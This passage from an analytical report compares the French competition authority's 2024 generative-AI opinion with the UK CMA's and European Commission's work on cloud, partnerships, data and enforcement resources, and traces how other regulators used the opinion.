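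At the May 2026 hearing, the presiding deputy asked whether France should do more to control partnerships between hyperscalers and French companies. Berkani replied that the Autorité could already act on partnerships that harmed competition. It does have that legal power, but its complaint in 2024 was that it often did not know enough about these deals to judge them. In its 2026 agents opinion, the Autorité recommended particular vigilance under competition law towards big digital companies' investments in competing agent developers. Its recommendations did not include the disclosure idea.

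### The means to enforce the rules

The fourth proposal called for competition authorities to stay vigilant and use all their tools. The Autorité wrote that it had the tools to act effectively, provided its resources were sufficient. In May 2026, Berkani told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that its resources were insufficient. The Autorité had about 200 staff, including just over 120 in its investigation services and only four data scientists. It had lost the equivalent of five full-time posts in two years.

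France had also given the Autorité powers to investigate under the DMA, but no extra staff. The Autorité had therefore carried out no such investigations of its own and only passed useful information to the Commission. Berkani called these investigations a luxury it could not afford. He had an obvious interest in asking parliament for money, but he was under oath and gave specific figures. He also thought the existing law was strong and that resources were now the main difficulty, which is a reason to doubt that further legislation would achieve much without more staff.

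The Autorité had particularly recommended interim measures, which are temporary orders an authority can issue before deciding a case. It thought they suited a fast-moving sector and noted that it had often issued them in under six months. It also thought the Commission used them less because EU law requires stronger evidence. However, the Commission ordered them in the dispute over rival AI assistants on WhatsApp.

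## Comparison with British and EU work, and use by other regulators

When the Autorité opened its inquiry in February 2024, the UK's CMA had been studying generative AI since May 2023 and the European Commission since January 2024. All three raised much the same concerns. Their agreement gives the French analysis some support, but makes it hard to tell which views other regulators took from the opinion and which they already held.

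### The three inquiries

In March 2023 the British government asked its regulators to think about how they could support the development and use of AI. The CMA responded with a review of foundation models, which it said was meant to build an early understanding of the market (*AI Foundation Models*, 2023). It consulted around 70 stakeholders, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *CMA Publishes Initial Report on AI Foundation Models and Guiding Principles* (2023), and published an initial report on 18 September 2023.

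The CMA was more worried by the time it published its update paper, *AI Foundation Models*, on 11 April 2024. "When we started this work, we were curious. Now, we have real concerns," its chief executive said in the press release.

On 9 January 2024, the Commission invited comments on competition in generative AI by 11 March. It also announced in *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds* (2024) that it was looking into partnerships between large digital companies and AI developers, and checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI under EU merger rules. It held a workshop on 28 June, the day of the French opinion. *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI* (Vandenborre, 2024) lists Cœuré among the keynote speakers.

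Three Commission officials then wrote up the results in a policy brief, *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori, 2024), published on 19 September. They take sole responsibility for its content, which does not necessarily reflect the Commission's official position. The brief therefore has less formal weight than the opinion, which the Autorité adopted as an institution. But the officials could draw on the Commission's ongoing investigations as well as about 120 contributions.

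| | CMA reports | Autorité de la concurrence opinion | Kowalski and colleagues' brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Market review with voluntary principles | Advisory opinion | Staff paper |
| Scope | Foundation models from inputs to users, including consumer protection | Mainly the design, training and fine-tuning of models | Generative AI upstream and downstream, plus virtual worlds |
| Evidence | Around 70 stakeholders for the first report, then further talks | Around 40 parties and 10 associations, interviews and a hearing | About 120 contributions on generative AI, a workshop, interviews and investigations |
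| Main risks | Restricted inputs, control of routes to users, partnerships | Lock-in, exclusivity, tying, minority investments | Restricted inputs, distorted choice downstream, collusion, margin squeezes, acquisitions that remove rivals |
| Response | Principles for companies and the CMA's own investigations | Ten proposals, mostly to public bodies | Monitoring and enforcement of existing law |

### What they agreed on

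All three authorities thought that developers needed chips, computing power, data and skilled staff, and that a few large companies had much better access to these than anyone else. None of them described the sector as stagnant, and the CMA noted that over 120 foundation models had come out between September 2023 and March 2024, bringing the known total to more than 330. Developers could still depend on a few companies, however. The CMA also counted over 90 partnerships and investments involving six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia.

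The CMA's initial report had already raised the concern about a data shortage that respondents later put to the Autorité. According to Clifford Chance's *AI Foundation Models* (2024), the report also said that companies with social networks may find private data easier to get. Kowalski and colleagues wrote that publishers' licences were already expensive enough to be a significant barrier for start-ups without a rich backer.

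The CMA also explained that a large company might want to restrict rivals because AI could disrupt the markets where the company is already strong. For example, a search company that also sells computing power has a reason to withhold it from a developer whose chatbot might replace search. This argument is stronger than one based on size alone because it explains both how a company could restrict rivals and why it might want to.

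The authorities were more ambivalent about partnerships. All of them accepted that start-ups may need a large partner's money and computing power. The CMA wanted to judge each deal on its merits, but suspected that companies had structured some to avoid merger control. It published a list of warning signs, such as one partner's power over a critical input or influence over how the other develops its models.

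The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate studies would normally provide, because the authorities talked to each other. The Autorité had interviewed both the CMA and the Commission. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge exchanges with the French, Hungarian, Portuguese and UK authorities and with the US Federal Trade Commission. The authorities also heard from some of the same witnesses, including Microsoft, which gave its views to both the Commission and the Autorité.

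### What companies and researchers told the Commission

The submissions to the Commission date from March 2024, more than three months before the opinion, so they show which arguments were already being made rather than reactions to it.

Microsoft argued that Google was the only company integrated at every level, from chips to a mobile app store, and that everyone else had to rely on partners. Reuters' *Microsoft singles out Google's competitive edge in generative AI* (2024) quotes Microsoft's claim that Google could train models on an estimated 14 billion YouTube videos that other developers could not use. Microsoft also thought Google and Apple were well placed to turn their voice assistants into leading AI products.

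This argument was convenient for Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion in OpenAI. The argument holds only if a mobile app store counts as a necessary level. The CMA listed Microsoft among the cloud providers that had released or announced their own AI chips, and the Autorité placed both Microsoft and Alphabet across the whole value chain. Kowalski and colleagues also treated Microsoft as an integrated company, alongside Google and Amazon.

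Microsoft's defence of partnerships was better. It told the Commission that partnerships let start-ups enter the market and kept other companies from gaining an unfair advantage through integration. It cited Anthropic, which had money from both Google and Amazon, and Cohere, a Canadian developer backed by Salesforce and Nvidia. A start-up with two rival investors probably has more freedom than one that a single company owns. But these examples are weak evidence about exclusive deals, such as the computing partnership Microsoft announced with OpenAI in 2019.

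Google replied in a comment to the press. Fox Business' *Microsoft tells European regulators Google has an edge in generative AI* quotes a spokesperson who hoped the Commission would look at companies with "a long history of locking-in customers" that were doing the same in AI. The spokesperson clearly meant Microsoft but did not name it. The two complaints are compatible, and the Autorité later took both cloud lock-in and Google's data seriously.

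The trade association CCIA Europe was more optimistic. In *Competition in Generative AI* (2024), it described a dynamic European market with many new entrants, and submitted a study it had commissioned from Copenhagen Economics. It still raised concerns about some partnerships.

In *Concurrence dans le domaine de l'IA générative*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, Küsters and Kullas (2024) saw no current competition problem in training data because they expected advanced models to need less and less of it. They made an exception for exclusive licences with media companies, which they wanted authorities to watch closely. The Autorité was more worried about data in general, and its evidence that developers were paying publishers large sums is difficult to reconcile with the think tank's optimism.

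Küsters and Kullas were at least as worried as the Autorité about computing power and models. They described foundation models as a winner-takes-most market, because training costs are high and users generally want the best model for their purpose. They also suggested that competition law could treat Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI as a single undertaking with strong market power. The Autorité did not go that far, and the Commission later concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Küsters and Kullas thought that competition might improve in the longer term, because Google's Gemini and Mistral AI's models were catching up.

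### Principles, proposals and enforcement

The authorities differed much more over what to do. The CMA urged companies to follow seven principles but could not fine those that did not. Bird & Bird's *Guiding the development of AI* lists the principles from the CMA's initial report: accountability, access, diversity, choice, flexibility, fair dealing and transparency. Fair dealing, for example, means that companies should not use anticompetitive bundling or favour their own products.

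The Autorité mostly addressed public bodies, which makes its proposals easier to check. Anyone can find out whether the French government adopted a decree on cloud credits, but it is much harder to establish whether a market has enough "diversity". But the Autorité depended on others for most of what it wanted, while the CMA could carry out much of its plan itself. The CMA was already investigating the cloud market and examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and it expected a new law to give it more powers over digital markets.

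The CMA also covered consumer protection, including chatbots that mislead their users. It expected to be able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law. But it was wary of AI regulation in general, because rules that only large companies can afford to follow would keep smaller ones out of the market. The Autorité had a similar concern about the AI Act and made it the subject of its third proposal.

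The opinion stands out most for its treatment of cloud marketplaces for AI models. In April 2024 the CMA mentioned them only in a footnote, calling them relatively new and suggesting that their owners might one day use them to control distribution. Less than three months later, the Autorité made them the subject of its first proposal. Küsters and Kullas had already warned in March that AI "app stores" could become an obstacle for start-ups if authorities did not intervene quickly, but the Autorité tied the concern to a specific law and enforcer.

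Kowalski and colleagues share the concern but do not adopt the remedy. One of their examples of a possible abuse is a marketplace owner that displays its own model prominently and pushes rivals' models down the page. Their discussion of the DMA, however, leaves out marketplaces and covers only the two ways of applying the law to AI that the Commission kept in its later review: through existing categories of service and through AI built into designated services.

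The Autorité had thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about market definition. Kowalski and colleagues at the Commission agreed that this required a full investigation but offered starting hypotheses, including separate markets for training data, cloud capacity and engineering talent. Since many developers were not yet earning much from their models, they suggested measuring market shares by users, amount of text processed or downloads. The choice of measure can make a large difference, as it did in the conflicting figures for AI agents in 2026.

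The Commission was also more definite than the Autorité about Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection's staff. The Autorité had said that authorities could examine such hiring under merger rules or as an attempt to exclude a competitor. According to Kowalski and colleagues, the Commission had concluded that this deal amounted to a merger because it transferred everything needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. The Commission's firmer view is not surprising, since it had a specific transaction to assess and information from both companies.

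### How the Commission's officials used the opinion

The policy brief is the clearest case of another regulator using the opinion. Kowalski and colleagues cite it in nine footnotes, usually with an issues paper from the Portuguese competition authority and the CMA's update paper. The footnotes support general points about the inputs developers need, the advantages of integrated companies, economies of scale, feedback from users and ecosystems of linked products. A further footnote, on the risks of partnerships, cites the opinion alongside the CMA's work, and another lists it among market studies.

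Most of these footnotes are "see also" references for points the officials could have made without the opinion. The officials had their own consultation to draw on, and the Portuguese paper dates from November 2023, before the French inquiry began. The footnotes are good evidence that the officials had read the opinion and found it consistent with their views, but poor evidence that it changed those views.

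Kowalski and colleagues cite the opinion on its own in only one footnote, for the point that access to public supercomputers lets more developers train and fine-tune models. This is close to the Autorité's fifth proposal, but the EU's supercomputing programme had already deployed eight such machines and was building a ninth in Germany.

The closest thing to a disagreement is about size. Kowalski and colleagues cite the opinion, among other papers, for the view that only developers with a critical mass of users can recover their investment, but they describe this as something people believed "until recently" and suggest that small models running on phones could start a different trend. The Autorité had also discussed smaller models but doubted that they would change much in the short term. The officials also hedge their suggestion, and they do not criticise the opinion.

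For cloud credits and other forms of lock-in, they cite the Autorité's 2023 opinion on cloud computing rather than the 2024 one, as French officials and legislators tend to do. The 2024 opinion would have been more useful here, since it gives the amounts cloud providers were offering AI start-ups.

The brief omits the two Autorité proposals that most directly concerned the Commission's use of the DMA, which were to designate marketplaces and to add minority investments to the acquisitions that gatekeepers report under Article 14. It does refer to Article 14 as a way to monitor problematic deals.

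### Vestager's speech and international statements

On 23 July 2024, less than four weeks after the opinion, the Commission, the CMA and the two US competition agencies issued a joint statement on generative AI. They said they were ready to prevent anticompetitive practices in the sector. The Autorité did not sign the statement, perhaps only because the Commission was acting for the EU.

On 30 September, Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, opened a webinar organised by the Autorité de la concurrence. The other speakers included Cœuré and the economist Daron Acemoglu. In *Speech by EVP Margrethe Vestager at the webinar on generative AI*, Vestager (2024) discussed a paper by Acemoglu and recommended the Commission's own brief. She did not mention the opinion. A commissioner will naturally promote her own institution's work, so the omission is not a snub, but the speech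 is not evidence of French influence either.

Vestager raised familiar concerns about large companies' control of inputs and distribution, and about acquisitions or hiring that remove a competitor. She also feared that too much "laissez faire" could let the market tip, as Cœuré would argue in Paris the following February. She viewed partnerships somewhat more favourably than the Autorité, which had written that they were not a problem in themselves. She called them pro-competitive in principle, with exclusivity as the main danger. Microsoft had made a similar case to the Commission in March.

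Vestager also wanted a way to review takeovers of important start-ups whose turnover is too low for the EU's merger thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to review the Inflection deal, but withdrew their requests after the EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2024, in the Illumina/Grail case, against the way the Commission had been accepting such referrals. The Autorité's tenth proposal was about minority investments instead. A power to review low-turnover takeovers would not have brought Microsoft's stake in OpenAI under merger review, because the Commission had decided that Microsoft did not control the company.

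On 3 and 4 October 2024, Cœuré attended a G7 competition summit in Rome. According to the Autorité de la concurrence (2024), the summit focused on generative AI and ended with a communiqué in which the G7 authorities and policymakers committed to protecting competition in the sector. The Autorité had a chance to press its views in person. But the G7 had already issued a communiqué on digital competition in November 2023, three months before the French inquiry opened, and the CMA and the Commission had both published their own findings before the Rome meeting.
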